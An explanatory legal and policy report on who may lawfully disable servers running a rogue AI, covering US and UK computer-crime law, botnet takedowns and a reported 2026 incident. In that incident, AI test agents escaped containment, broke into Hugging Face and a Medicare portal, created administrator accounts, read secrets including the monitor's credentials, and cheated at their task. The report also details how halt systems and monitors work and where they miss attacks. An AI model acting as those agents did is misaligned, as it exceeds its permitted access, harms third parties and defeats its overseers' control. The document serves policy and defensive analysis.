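# Who may attack servers that host a rogue AI: civilian volunteers, hack-back law and official authority

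## Rogue AI, the servers it runs on, and the general ban on hacking them

A rogue AI is an AI system that keeps acting outside the control of the people responsible for it, whatever the cause. It may have copied itself out of a test environment, someone may have stolen and released it, or its operators may have lost the means to switch it off. People outside government, such as security researchers, technology companies and volunteers, might want to disable the servers it runs on and might be able to reach them over the internet. In most countries, doing so would be a crime unless the server's owner agreed or the state had given them authority. Ordinary computer-crime law applies, which legislatures wrote with human hackers in mind and which has no special rule for AI.

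Policy researchers more often speak of "loss of control". *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the American research institute RAND, defines this as a situation in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. "Rogue AI" is the wider term, since a system can be rogue before it has harmed anyone. The study lists autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself to new machines, among the warning signs researchers have already seen. It also found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. A private person who believed a rogue AI was running on a particular server would therefore probably have no official declaration to cite.

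### Why stopping it means acting on someone's computer

An AI model is software made up of a large file of numbers, called weights, and the programs that run them. It does nothing until a physical machine runs it. To stop the AI, people have to end each running copy or cut it off from the network, and either way they act on equipment that someone owns. "Host" can mean the server on which a copy runs or the person or company that operates it.

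Hosts fall into four kinds, which differ in who could agree to a shutdown and how likely they are to do it.

- The developer's own servers. The AI has slipped its controls but still runs on machines that its developer owns or leases. The developer can end the processes, erase the copies or pull the plug.
- Cloud capacity rented under false details. The AI, or a person helping it, has opened an account with a cloud company under an invented name. The company owns the hardware and can close the account, but it does not know what this customer is running until somebody tells it.
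- A hijacked machine. The AI has broken into a computer whose owner knows nothing, such as a university server or an office router. The owner would probably welcome help, but someone has to find the owner first, and the machine may be doing other work that people depend on.
- A private cluster whose owner willingly runs the AI. The one person who could consent to a shutdown knows what is on the machines and refuses.

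It can be hard to tell from outside whether a server belongs to a willing accomplice or a victim. Human attackers already exploit this. *Cyber Offense* (Raghavan, Engelking and Tang, 2026), a legal analysis whose first two authors are former US federal prosecutors, notes that sophisticated attackers routinely work through other people's compromised systems, including corporate servers, academic networks and personal devices.

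### The range of disruptive acts

Disruption means any act that stops or degrades a server. The table lists these acts roughly from least to most intrusive. Its last column names who can normally carry out each act without special legal authority, because the machine, network or account is theirs to manage.

| Act | What it does | Who needs no special authority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting to the host | Tells the operator what is running on the machine | Anyone |
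| Suspending an account | Ends a customer's access and stops the machines they rent | The cloud or hosting company, under its contract |
| Blocking traffic or domains | Stops data reaching or leaving a server, or stops its web name from working | A network operator on its own network; the company that manages the domain name |
| Redirecting traffic | Sends data meant for one server to another that defenders run | Whoever controls the domain name or network in question |
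| Remote access to delete software | Removes the AI through a login from elsewhere | The host, or someone the host has asked |
| Flooding a server | Sends so much traffic that the server cannot respond | The host, for instance as a stress test |
| Destroying data | Erases or scrambles what the machine holds, well beyond the AI itself | The owner of the machine and the data |
| Physical damage | Cuts the power or wrecks the hardware | The owner of the hardware |

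When hijacked machines try to contact their controller, redirection sends them to a different server, which defenders call a "sinkhole", and the controller loses touch with them. A company that doesn't control the domain or network can sometimes get a court to order the redirection.

The order is only rough, because an act that reaches further into a machine does not always do wider harm. Deleting one program through a login means entering the machine but can be precise. Flooding comes after deletion in the table because, although it involves no entry, it affects everyone who depends on the same server or connection. Even careful acts are hard to confine on cloud hosts, where one physical machine usually serves several customers. Raghavan and colleagues warn that an operation against a single virtual machine (a simulated computer that a customer rents) may affect the shared hardware underneath.

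Even a successful act against one host may not stop the AI, because closing an account does not affect copies elsewhere. Somani and colleagues caution that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger. This risk is a reason to act fast, but it might also tempt a capable outsider to log in to the server without permission instead of reporting it to the host.

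### The American offences

The main American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), section 1030 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code. Two groups of its offences matter here, those about access and those about damage.

A person commits the access offence by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, or exceeding the access they have, and thereby obtaining information from a "protected computer". That term includes any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce or communication, even one outside the United States, so it covers practically every server on the internet. Someone who logs in without permission just to check whether the AI is there has probably committed this offence.

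The damage offence comes in three forms:

- knowingly sending a program, code or command and thereby intentionally causing damage without authorisation;
- intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorisation and recklessly causing damage;
- intentionally accessing one without authorisation and causing both damage and loss, even without recklessness.

The statute defines "damage" broadly, as anything that leaves data, software or a computer system less intact or harder to use. Deleting a running copy of an AI impairs the availability of a program, and the definition has no exception for programs that the machine's owner never wanted. Flooding a system with traffic impairs its availability, and the first form of the offence does not require the sender to have gained access.

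The maximum sentence for a first access offence is one year in prison, or five in some cases, such as when the offender acted for financial gain. Intentional damage carries up to ten years on a first conviction if it caused one of a list of harms, which includes losses of at least $5,000 in a year, a threat to public health or safety, and damage to ten or more protected computers within a year. A volunteer who wiped an AI from ten servers would meet that last condition. The $5,000 threshold is also fairly easy to meet, since the U.S. Code defines loss to include the victim's costs of investigating and restoring the system and any revenue lost while it was down. If intentional damage recklessly causes a death, as it might if the hijacked machine belongs to a hospital, the maximum is life. The same section punishes attempts and conspiracies, which would matter to a group that planned an operation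 together, and it lets the victim sue in most of the listed cases.

The CFAA exempts the lawfully authorised work of American law-enforcement and intelligence agencies. Volunteers do not qualify for that exemption merely because they share the agencies' aims.

### The British offences

The United Kingdom's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* has a similar structure. Section 1 makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to gain access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The maximum sentence is two years. Section 3 covers unauthorised acts by anyone who intends to impair a computer or program, or to hinder access to it, or is reckless about doing so. Temporary impairment is enough, and the maximum is ten years. Section 3ZA, added in 2015, covers acts that cause or risk serious damage to human welfare, the environment, the economy or national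 security. The maximum is 14 years, or life if the act causes or significantly risks serious damage to national security, or loss of life, illness or injury on a serious scale.

The British text is more explicit than the American one about deletion. Under section 17 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, a person who alters or erases a program has "secured access" to it. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Computer Misuse Act* guidance, which prosecutors in England and Wales use, cites the 2006 case of *DPP v Lennon* to show that section 3 should be considered in denial-of-service cases, where a server is flooded with traffic. Physical damage mostly falls under the older property offence of "criminal damage", which covers changes to a computer's contents only if they impair the machine's physical condition.

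People who help can also commit an offence. Section 3A makes it a crime to make or supply a tool, including a program, intending that someone use it for one of these offences. The Act applies when either the person or the target computer is in the country, so it still covers a volunteer in London who attacks a server in Brazil. Acting across a border also raises the question of the other state's sovereignty.

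### The treaty behind them

These two statutes resemble each other partly because the underlying list of crimes is international. The Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime*, usually called the Budapest Convention, opened for signature in 2001, and the United States and the United Kingdom are both parties. It does not punish anyone directly. Each state that joins has to create certain offences in its own law, and Articles 2 to 5 list the ones that bear on servers:

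- Article 2, illegal access: entering the whole or any part of a computer system.
- Article 3, illegal interception: using technical means to capture non-public transmissions of data, a risk for anyone who redirects traffic and then reads it.
- Article 4, data interference: damaging, deleting, altering or suppressing data, which by the treaty's definition includes programs.
- Article 5, system interference: seriously hindering a computer from working.

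All four apply only to acts that are intentional and "without right". The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), a non-binding guide to the treaty, compares deleting data to destroying a physical object and gives denial-of-service attacks as an example of serious hindering. It also says that merely sending an e-mail to a system is not "access", so e-mailing a warning to the host would not count as access.

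One option in Article 2 of the treaty lets a state limit the offence of illegal access to cases of dishonest intent. In a country that took up this option, a person who broke in only to look for a rogue AI might not commit the offence. The drafters allowed it because some governments doubted that harmless intrusion, or intrusion that exposes security flaws, deserved punishment. Articles 4 and 5 have no such option, and only let a state confine data interference to cases of serious harm. So even in a country that requires dishonest intent for illegal access, the treaty provides no such exemption for a well-meaning intruder who deletes or disables something.

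### Why a good motive is not authorisation

The elements of the American and British offences mostly concern what a person did, what they intended and knew, and whether they had permission. None of them depends on whether the person was trying to help. "I meant to delete it, because it was dangerous" is, on its face, an admission of intent. Raghavan and colleagues conclude that the CFAA prohibits technical attacks on an attacker's infrastructure "regardless of why and who executes them", and that legal exposure is nearly certain.

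Aspen Digital, a technology-policy programme of the Aspen Institute, is slightly more cautious in an essay on hacking back, which means entering or disrupting someone else's computer without the owner's consent in response to an attack. It rates flooding and malware attacks by private parties as "likely impermissible" and says the outer limits of the CFAA are uncertain. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person with authorised access does not break the CFAA by using it for an improper purpose. This suggests that a good purpose would not make unauthorised access lawful either, but the court did not decide that question, and Aspen Digital says only that purpose "might be irrelevant".

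On the other side, courts sometimes read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. Some writers also draw on the old common-law right of self-help, which lets the victim of a theft take limited, non-violent steps to get property back. This second argument seems weak for a rogue AI. It fits a developer whose model has been stolen better than a volunteer, who has no property to recover. Even for the developer, disabling another person's machine goes well beyond retrieving one's own goods. A separate defence of necessity, which has its own conditions, excuses an unlawful act done to avert a greater harm. It would excuse the act only afterwards and would not amount to permission.

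Motive does count at other stages. English courts treat it as relevant to the sentence, as the Court of Appeal did in the 2012 case of Glen Mangham, who had broken into Facebook's computers and altered programs, costing the company $200,000. The Crown Prosecution Service also tells prosecutors to consider whether the offender mainly sought money. A volunteer could reasonably hope for leniency on both grounds, but would depend on officials' discretion after the event.

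Britain may go further for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities. According to Computing's *Government to reform Computer Misuse Act* (2025), the security minister Dan Jarvis promised them a statutory defence if they follow certain safeguards. By May 2026 Jen Ellis, an independent adviser to the government, was telling The Record that the proposal was "much narrower" than researchers had hoped. Even the broad version Jarvis described was about finding and reporting flaws, not deleting software from a stranger's server.

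### Whose consent counts

Unlike a good motive, the owner's permission removes an element of the offence, because access is then no longer "without authorisation" or "without right". According to the Council of Europe report, testing or protecting a system is lawful when its owner or operator has authorised it. Aspen Digital explains that the US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 similarly lets a private company operate defensive measures on its own systems, and on another company's systems with written authorisation, as long as the measures do not substantially harm a third party's systems.

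Under section 17 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, an act is authorised only if the person doing it is responsible for the computer and entitled to decide whether the act may be done, or has the consent of someone who is. A developer whose model has been stolen might argue that it is entitled to control access to the model wherever it runs. That argument is at least available for the section 1 offence, where the test is about control over the program or data. It fails for section 3, where the test is responsibility for the computer, because owning the AI does not make a company responsible for the server.

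Consent covers only the acts the owner agreed to, so permission to look around a server doesn't include wiping its disk. Permission obtained by deception may not count. If the machine is shared, its other users can still bring their own claims when the operation damages their systems, even if one owner consented.

Suppose a copy of a rogue AI is running on a server in a Manchester data centre, rented under a false name, and a volunteer in Leeds finds a way to log in. Logging in would be unauthorised access under section 1, and deleting the copy would be an unauthorised act intended to impair a program under section 3, which carries a maximum sentence of ten years. If the volunteer phones the hosting company instead, one of its engineers can check the report, suspend the account under the company's terms and delete the copy with the same command. The engineer commits no offence, because the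 company is responsible for the computer and has decided to remove the program. The volunteer may also delete the copy if the company asks them to.

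## The AI agent escapes of 2026 and who stopped them

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An agent is an AI model that carries out a long task by itself, using software tools. The agents were taking a test of hacking skill when they left the environment meant to contain them, and they took data and login credentials from Hugging Face. As in the Manchester example, the people who ran the machines stopped the agents. Hugging Face removed them from its servers, and OpenAI ended the test runs on its own.

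Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, objects to calling these agents rogue. In Stokel-Walker's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (2026), Woodward argues that they pursued the task they had and cheated to complete it. That seems a fair account of the cause, but it makes little difference to who could stop them. For at least ten days the agents acted outside OpenAI's control because OpenAI did not know what they were doing.

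### Who noticed and who acted

The table draws on Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and on a later technical report by OpenAI.

| July 2026 | Who | What they did | Authority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By 16 July | Hugging Face | Detected the intrusion, removed the agents' access, rebuilt machines, replaced stolen credentials | Operator of the machines |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | Published an account and said it had told law enforcement | None needed |
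| 17 July | OpenAI | Asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was affected | A customer's enquiry |
| 19 July | OpenAI | Received an alert about its own systems and began stopping the test runs | Operator of the test |
| 20 July | Both | Compared evidence and found they were investigating the same agents | Voluntary cooperation |
| 23 to 29 July | OpenAI | Shut down the main model involved and its relatives | Owner of the models |

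Fortune (2026) dates the attack to 9–13 July. The worst of it fell on a weekend. According to OpenAI, the agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face detected them with a monitoring system that uses a language model to separate serious security signals from routine ones. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend delayed its response.

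OpenAI noticed the attack on Hugging Face later than Hugging Face did. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July, six days after the attack ended, and that alert concerned agents' activity inside OpenAI's own network. Staff had seen an earlier sign on 5 July, when they noticed unusual activity on an internal system they were recovering from an outage. They opened a security incident that day and rebuilt the system the next, but agents had reached the internet again by 8 July.

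Responders took another five and a half hours after the alert to begin stopping the runs. In that time, agents created an administrator account and read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. Overnight, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had made and disabled 311 software repositories that agents had been using to message one another.

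OpenAI and Hugging Face were able to link the agents to the incident Hugging Face was investigating because OpenAI had preserved the agents' files. The agents had stored material in an account on another company's platform, and on 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in that material. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials and had found the same account and an OpenAI server name in its own investigation. OpenAI announced its models' involvement the next day.

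OpenAI then had to find everything that was running the models. By 23 July its staff had reported that all work involving the main model's family was shut down. On 29 July they found one more saved version of a model from that family, with little traffic, and shut it down too. They had missed it for six days, even though OpenAI had the legal right to search this infrastructure and a strong reason to do so. An outsider searching for copies on strangers' servers would lack the access and records that made this search possible.

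### The Medicare portal and late notification

An earlier break-in went undetected for much longer. On 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while researching medical spending. It retrieved public and non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

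Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of government e-mails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament:

- OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, during a review of billions of past agent runs.
- OpenAI wrote to Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, another 29 days later. It used an address meant for security tip-offs from the public.
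- The agency's security staff found the message about 36 hours later, in a daily sweep of that inbox, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September.
- The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after OpenAI's e-mail.

The first delay was a failure of detection, which may be hard to avoid when a company runs agents on that scale. The 29 days are harder to excuse, because OpenAI knew by then whose server it was. Only Services Australia was entitled to inspect and repair the portal, and it had no particular reason to do either until it heard from OpenAI. If the agent had left something running there, it could have stayed for most of those 29 days.

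The government's internal delay also matters, because a volunteer who reports a rogue AI to a public inbox, as an outsider normally would, might wait a day and a half for anyone to read the message. The message in this case was signed by OpenAI, and that did not speed up the response.

Hollingworth reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (2026) that three other Australian government systems may have been affected and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had complained to OpenAI's chief executive about the late disclosure. OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and its handling of the response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

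### The shutdown systems that followed

According to Constantin's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026), OpenAI's automated alerts now page researchers and security engineers, who must pause the flagged activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 2 September the company told two members of Congress that it was also working on automatic shutdown, but it did not give them the logs of the July incident.

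By early November, OpenAI had a central halt system. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes how the system tracks every job in which a model produces output on the company's research infrastructure, and stops a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), a Chinese news report, the monitoring system sends Control Room the identifier of a job that has to stop. The next time that job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software briefly stores recent permissions, and OpenAI is trying to bring it close to zero. If Control Room fails, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until Control Room is back.

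The system covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and the company is extending it to other research. OpenAI's public services run on a separate architecture with their own emergency procedures. Under safeguards published on 18 November, OpenAI also trains models without an internet connection and automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

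The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC. If the 30-minute rule and the 35-second halt had been in place, and responders had been unable to dismiss the alert, the runs would have stopped by about 12:34, more than two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets. That would still have been far too late for Hugging Face, because someone at OpenAI would have had to notice the agents more than a week earlier. OpenAI says that its current monitoring, which reads the reasoning a model writes down as it works, would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made that estimate in hindsight, but earlier detection does address the main delay, since the 35 seconds start only once a person or a monitoring program has decided to stop the job.

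Detection is far from reliable elsewhere too. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* gives Anthropic's figures for the monitoring that the company described with an earlier one of its Claude models, Opus 4.6. Anthropic tested the monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. It caught eight of the attacks in all ten tests and missed half of the 40 in all ten.

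### What a developer's switch cannot reach

Control Room works because the software that runs OpenAI's models requires its permission. Someone who ran a stolen copy on their own server would use software without that requirement. "Agent Kill Switch", a product from the Salesforce subsidiary MuleSoft, has the same limit. According to Axios, it stops an agent by blocking the credentials the agent needs. That could badly hamper an agent that depends on a company's accounts, but it would not affect a model running on a machine the company does not manage, with credentials from somewhere else.

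A model can also be outside its developer's systems for ordinary reasons, such as testing by a contractor. In August, Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked a third party after a testing company misconfigured the model's internet access, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on the website of US Rep. Ted Lieu's office. If a contractor runs a test on its own machines, it may be the only one able to stop the test quickly.

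Hugging Face did not know in mid-July whether its attacker was using a commercial model or an open-weight one, which anyone can download and run. No developer could have switched off an open-weight model. Axios mentions one proposal that would also cover other people's hardware. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, suggested in 2024 that advanced AI chips should not run without a valid licence. The countries with access to such chips would have to agree to build this in, and existing versions of the technology would need to be made harder to bypass. Until such a system exists, stopping a copy on someone else's server depends on the host, or on someone with legal power over the host.

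### What the victim could lawfully have done

On its own systems, Hugging Face could do nearly everything the emergency called for. It could block traffic, evict the agents, rebuild machines, cancel credentials and keep the logs as evidence. It also controlled some of the infrastructure the agents relied on. The agents had been sending commands to the hijacked machines through a public dataset on Hugging Face's site, which the company was free to take down. They had also connected a hijacked outside machine to its private network, and Hugging Face could cut that connection from its own end without touching the outside machine.

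Analysing the evidence was harder. Hugging Face wanted to use language models to help read its logs of more than 17,000 actions, but the safety filters on commercial models blocked the requests because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own hardware, and finished in hours what it says would usually take days.

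The CFAA would have barred the company from then attacking OpenAI's servers without OpenAI's permission, since the statute has no exception for victims of an attack and the agents' break-in did not count as permission. The only real room for argument is in the borderline cases where Aspen Digital described the CFAA as uncertain, and wiping or flooding a developer's servers is far from borderline.

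A counter-attack might well have hit the wrong target, too. On 16 July Hugging Face could not identify its attacker. The agents had worked through public services, many short-lived virtual machines and a hijacked application that belonged to a customer of the cloud company Modal. Anyone who attacked the apparent source of the traffic might well have disabled the application of that customer, who was also a victim. They might also have destroyed the kind of files that let the two companies identify the agents four days later.

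A victim that knows whose agents are attacking it can ask the developer to stop them and, if the developer refuses, go to court. *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), an advisory from the American law firm Alston & Bird, points out that the CFAA lets a victim with qualifying losses seek an injunction as well as damages. The nearest precedent is *Amazon v. Perplexity*, about an AI-powered browser that shopped on Amazon through its users' accounts. The court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, largely because the access had continued after Amazon expressly revoked permission. A victim is therefore probably wise to tell the developer in writing that the access is unauthorised. But the injunction is on hold while Perplexity appeals, and an attack like the one in July would be over long before a court could rule.

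### Who is liable for the agents' intrusion

If a person had done what the agents did, it would clearly have been a crime. But the CFAA requires that the defendant acted intentionally or knowingly, and an AI agent is not a defendant, so prosecutors would have to prove that a person or company had that state of mind. According to Alston & Bird, no court had decided a criminal case about autonomous hacking by an agent as of July 2026.

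The firm distinguishes three situations. Someone who tells an agent to hack a third party is liable as if they had used any other tool. Someone who gives a capable agent vague instructions may be liable if unauthorised access was a foreseeable result, especially if they deliberately avoided learning how the agent worked, which courts call wilful blindness. If an agent does something neither its developer nor its operator anticipated, criminal intent is hard to prove.

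The Hugging Face intrusion looks most like the third situation. OpenAI did ask its agents to hack, but inside a test environment. *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, in The Record, reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent". Alston & Bird add that ignored warnings or disabled safety controls could change the analysis. A prosecutor could point to the security incident that OpenAI opened on 5 July, and to its acknowledgement that one of the two models ran with reduced safeguards. I would not expect that to be enough for a conviction over the July events, since weakened safeguards are normal in a test of hacking ability. The prosecutor's case gets stronger with each later escape, because developers can no longer call such behaviour unforeseeable.

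Civil claims are easier to bring. Under a recent California law, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system generally cannot avoid civil liability solely by arguing that the system acted autonomously. A negligence claim would also not require proof of intent. The Modal customer whose application the agents hijacked would face little legal risk under the CFAA, because it neither knew of the intrusion nor intended it.

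### Powers to order a shutdown

None of the steps in July depended on a government order. Since 2 August 2026, Article 93 of the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model from the EU market, as Constantin notes. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. The power suits models that are on sale, but the main model in the Hugging Face intrusion was for internal research only, so there was nothing to withdraw from the market. A recall order to a developer also would not stop a copy on a server the developer doesn't control.

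CBS News reported in October that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer-protection law, had subpoenaed both companies. A subpoena obtains evidence but does not halt a model. To stop a company's conduct, the agency would have to go further, such as by asking a court for an injunction. Members of Congress were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August, according to the article on Lieu's website.

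## Botnet takedowns, with and without a court order

Governments and companies already remove unwanted software from thousands of other people's computers at once, usually to break up a botnet, which is a group of hijacked computers that someone controls without their owners' knowledge. A takedown is a coordinated operation to cut malicious software off from the machines or addresses it depends on. These operations are the closest working precedent for disabling a rogue AI that has spread to many hosts.

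Most takedowns target the servers or domain names that the operators use to send commands to the hijacked computers. A few also delete the malware from those computers. Deleting it would normally breach the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), so the FBI does it under a search warrant.

### How the FBI deleted PlugX

PlugX is malware that lets its operators explore, copy and delete files on Windows computers. One version spreads through USB sticks, and the US government attributes it to Mustang Panda, a hacking group it says the Chinese government pays. Each computer infected with this version contacts one fixed internet address for instructions. In September 2023 the French security company Sekoia bought that address for $7, according to The Record's *China-linked PlugX malware infections found in more than 170 countries*. Between 90,000 and 100,000 different internet addresses then contacted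 it every day.

Sekoia discovered that it could order the malware to delete itself. The company was unusually well placed to clean up strangers' computers because it had openly bought the address that the infected machines were already contacting, and could remove the malware with a short reply. Its researchers still did not send the command, because they worried about the legal consequences of changing other people's computers on that scale. They left the decision to the authorities of each country.

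In the United States, that meant going to a judge. On 28 August 2024 a federal court in Pennsylvania issued the first of nine warrants, each lasting 14 days. The Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure*, in which an FBI agent set out the case for the last of them, describes the procedure:

1. An infected computer contacts the command server, to which French police have gained access.
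2. The server asks the computer for its internet address, which shows whether it is in the United States.
3. If it is, the server sends the self-delete command.
4. The malware deletes its files and the settings that start it with Windows, stops running and removes what is left of itself.

The FBI tested the command beforehand and told the court that it did not affect any legitimate files or functions. The warrant did not allow agents to copy the owners' files. The court also let the FBI delay telling owners until 11 January 2025, because publicity could have given the hackers time to change the malware. The FBI then sent internet providers notices to pass on to their customers.

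The last warrant expired on 3 January 2025. By then the operation had deleted PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks, according to the Justice Department. The agent had reported that at least 45,000 American IP addresses had contacted the server since September 2023, but one computer can use many addresses over a year, so the difference between the two figures doesn't show how many infected machines the FBI missed.

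The operation did not remove the malware from infected USB sticks or from computers without an internet connection, so a cleaned machine could be reinfected. Sekoia had devised a second method that could also clean attached drives by running new code on the computer, but the campaign mainly used the self-delete command because it was less intrusive, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*.

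Outside the United States, 22 countries expressed interest in removing the malware and ten went ahead, under the supervision of Paris prosecutors and French police. Sekoia built a website where each country's officials could choose which networks to clean, and its system then sent 59,475 removal commands to 5,539 addresses. Sekoia had earlier declined to do this work alone, and did it only after public authorities had decided to proceed.

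### What Rule 41 allows

The legal basis for the American warrants was Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which governs search warrants. Federal judges could once normally authorise searches only within their own district. An amendment that took effect on 1 December 2016 removed this limit in two situations, as Coppage, in *The New Rule 41*, explains. One is where someone has used technical means to conceal a computer's location. The other is the one that matters for botnets. A judge may authorise remote searches outside the district if:

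- the investigation concerns a violation of the CFAA's damage offences;
- the computers to be searched are protected computers that someone has damaged without authorisation;
- those computers are in five or more federal districts.

Leslie Caldwell, then head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, presented the Rule 41 amendment as a change in which judge investigators could ask for a warrant. In *Rule 41 Changes Ensure a Judge May Consider Warrants*, Caldwell argued that without the amendment investigators might need simultaneous warrants in as many as 94 districts, and that it allowed no search the law did not already permit.

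The rule allows agents to search and to "seize or copy" information, but it does not mention deletion. The PlugX warrant dealt with this by treating the malware as evidence and as an instrument of the crime, so that deleting it counted as a seizure.

### Mail servers, routers and websites

The FBI had used the same rule in 2021 to clean up servers running Microsoft Exchange, a program that handles an organisation's e-mail. Hackers had exploited flaws in Exchange to install "web shells", small programs that let them return and control the server. Many owners removed the shells after Microsoft disclosed the attacks on 2 March, but hundreds remained at the end of the month. The FBI told the court that most of the remaining owners were unlikely to act, because the shells were hard to find or the owners lacked the skill to remove them.

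According to the Justice Department's *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents and [Proposed] Order* (2021), agents had permission to enter the shells with the hackers' passwords, copy each shell as evidence and order the server to delete it. They had tested the command on an FBI server and briefed an outside expert on the code. The warrant period began on 9 April, 38 days after Microsoft's disclosure, and the government announced the result on 13 April. It e-mailed owners whose contact details were public and asked internet providers to notify others.

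The operation removed only one group's web shells. The Justice Department (2021) warned that the operation had not fixed the flaws in Exchange or looked for anything else the hackers had installed. If a server's owner took no action, an intruder could still have been on the network. The same could happen with a rogue AI if officials deleted the copy they knew about but left the way in open.

Later operations have changed device settings as well as malware. In April 2026 the FBI announced that it had acted on home and small-office routers in more than 23 US states that Russian military intelligence had hijacked to redirect internet traffic. Agents restored the routers' normal settings and closed the route the hackers had used. The Justice Department said owners could undo the changes with the reset button, so a mistaken change would be much easier to repair than a mistaken deletion.

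In November 2026 the FBI and its partners removed Gootloader malware from more than 100 servers, including hijacked websites. The Justice Department's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) reports that investigators also seized the domains used to control it. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that tracks infections, helped identify and notify victims. These servers are more like the machines an AI would probably run on than home routers are.

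### The dispute over these warrants

Some lawyers who approve of the results doubt the legal basis. After the Exchange operation, Schwarz, a former cybercrime prosecutor, argued in *The FBI's New Malware Eradication Service Is on Thin Legal Ice* that Rule 41 exists to help investigators gather evidence, whereas the FBI's main purpose was to remove code. Schwarz also argued that the CFAA exempts lawfully authorised police work but does not itself authorise any, so the operation's legality depends on whether Rule 41 authorised it.

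The amendment's history partly supports the government. According to an explanation that the Justice Department quoted in a later court filing, the change would let investigators remotely install software on many victims' computers under one warrant. The amendment's drafters therefore clearly expected agents to alter victims' machines. But the passage concerns installing software to search and seize information, and it does not settle whether agents may delete malware as an end in itself.

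Edgar (2024), who teaches cybersecurity at Brown University and Harvard Law School, argues more broadly in *Recent Botnet Takedowns Allow U.S. Government to Reach Into Private Devices* that a judge deciding on a search warrant hears only the government's side and only has to ask whether there is probable cause. The judge doesn't have to consider whether the operation will work or what could go wrong. Edgar also worries that the government could use the same reasoning to delete any code it considers illegal, such as encryption software if Congress banned it.

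Edgar wants Congress to authorise these clean-ups directly, but only on devices hijacked from innocent owners, and only if the operation does not disturb the devices' normal functions or copy other data. Courts could take independent technical advice, and the government would have to report mistakes to them. These safeguards seem well suited to an AI running on a hijacked university server. Because the authority would cover only hijacked devices, it would not permit action against a cluster whose owner runs the AI willingly.

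The existing rule has a similar limit. A willing owner's machine is not a computer that someone has "damaged without authorization", and the same is probably true of cloud capacity rented under a false name. Even with hijacked machines, a judge might ask whether there was any crime to investigate if nobody intended the AI to break in, a difficulty that did not arise with PlugX.

Edgar also describes an older approach that avoided these problems. In the 2011 operation against the Coreflood botnet, the FBI gave internet providers the addresses of infected machines, and the providers offered their customers removal tools. The number of infected American computers fell from almost 800,000 to under 100,000. If the software can copy itself, though, the remaining machines could matter a great deal.

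### Seizing domains through the civil courts

A company can also obtain a court order itself. Microsoft has filed around 40 such cases since 2008, according to its *Scaling cybercrime disruption through innovation and AI* (2026). It typically sues a botnet's operators, whose names it may not know, and shows the judge how their malware harms Microsoft and its customers. The judge can then order the companies that manage the operators' domain names to transfer or block those names. Infected computers that look up a transferred name then reach Microsoft's sinkhole.

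The table gives four recent examples, mostly from Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*.

| Date | Target | Court | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2025 | Lumma Stealer, malware that steals passwords | Federal court in Georgia | Seizure of about 2,300 domains, with more than 1,300 redirected to Microsoft |
| September 2025 | RaccoonO365, a service selling phishing kits | Federal court in New York | Seizure of 338 domains |
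| January 2026 | RedVDS, which rented virtual computers to criminals | Courts in Florida and the UK | Seizure of infrastructure; marketplaces and customer portals offline |
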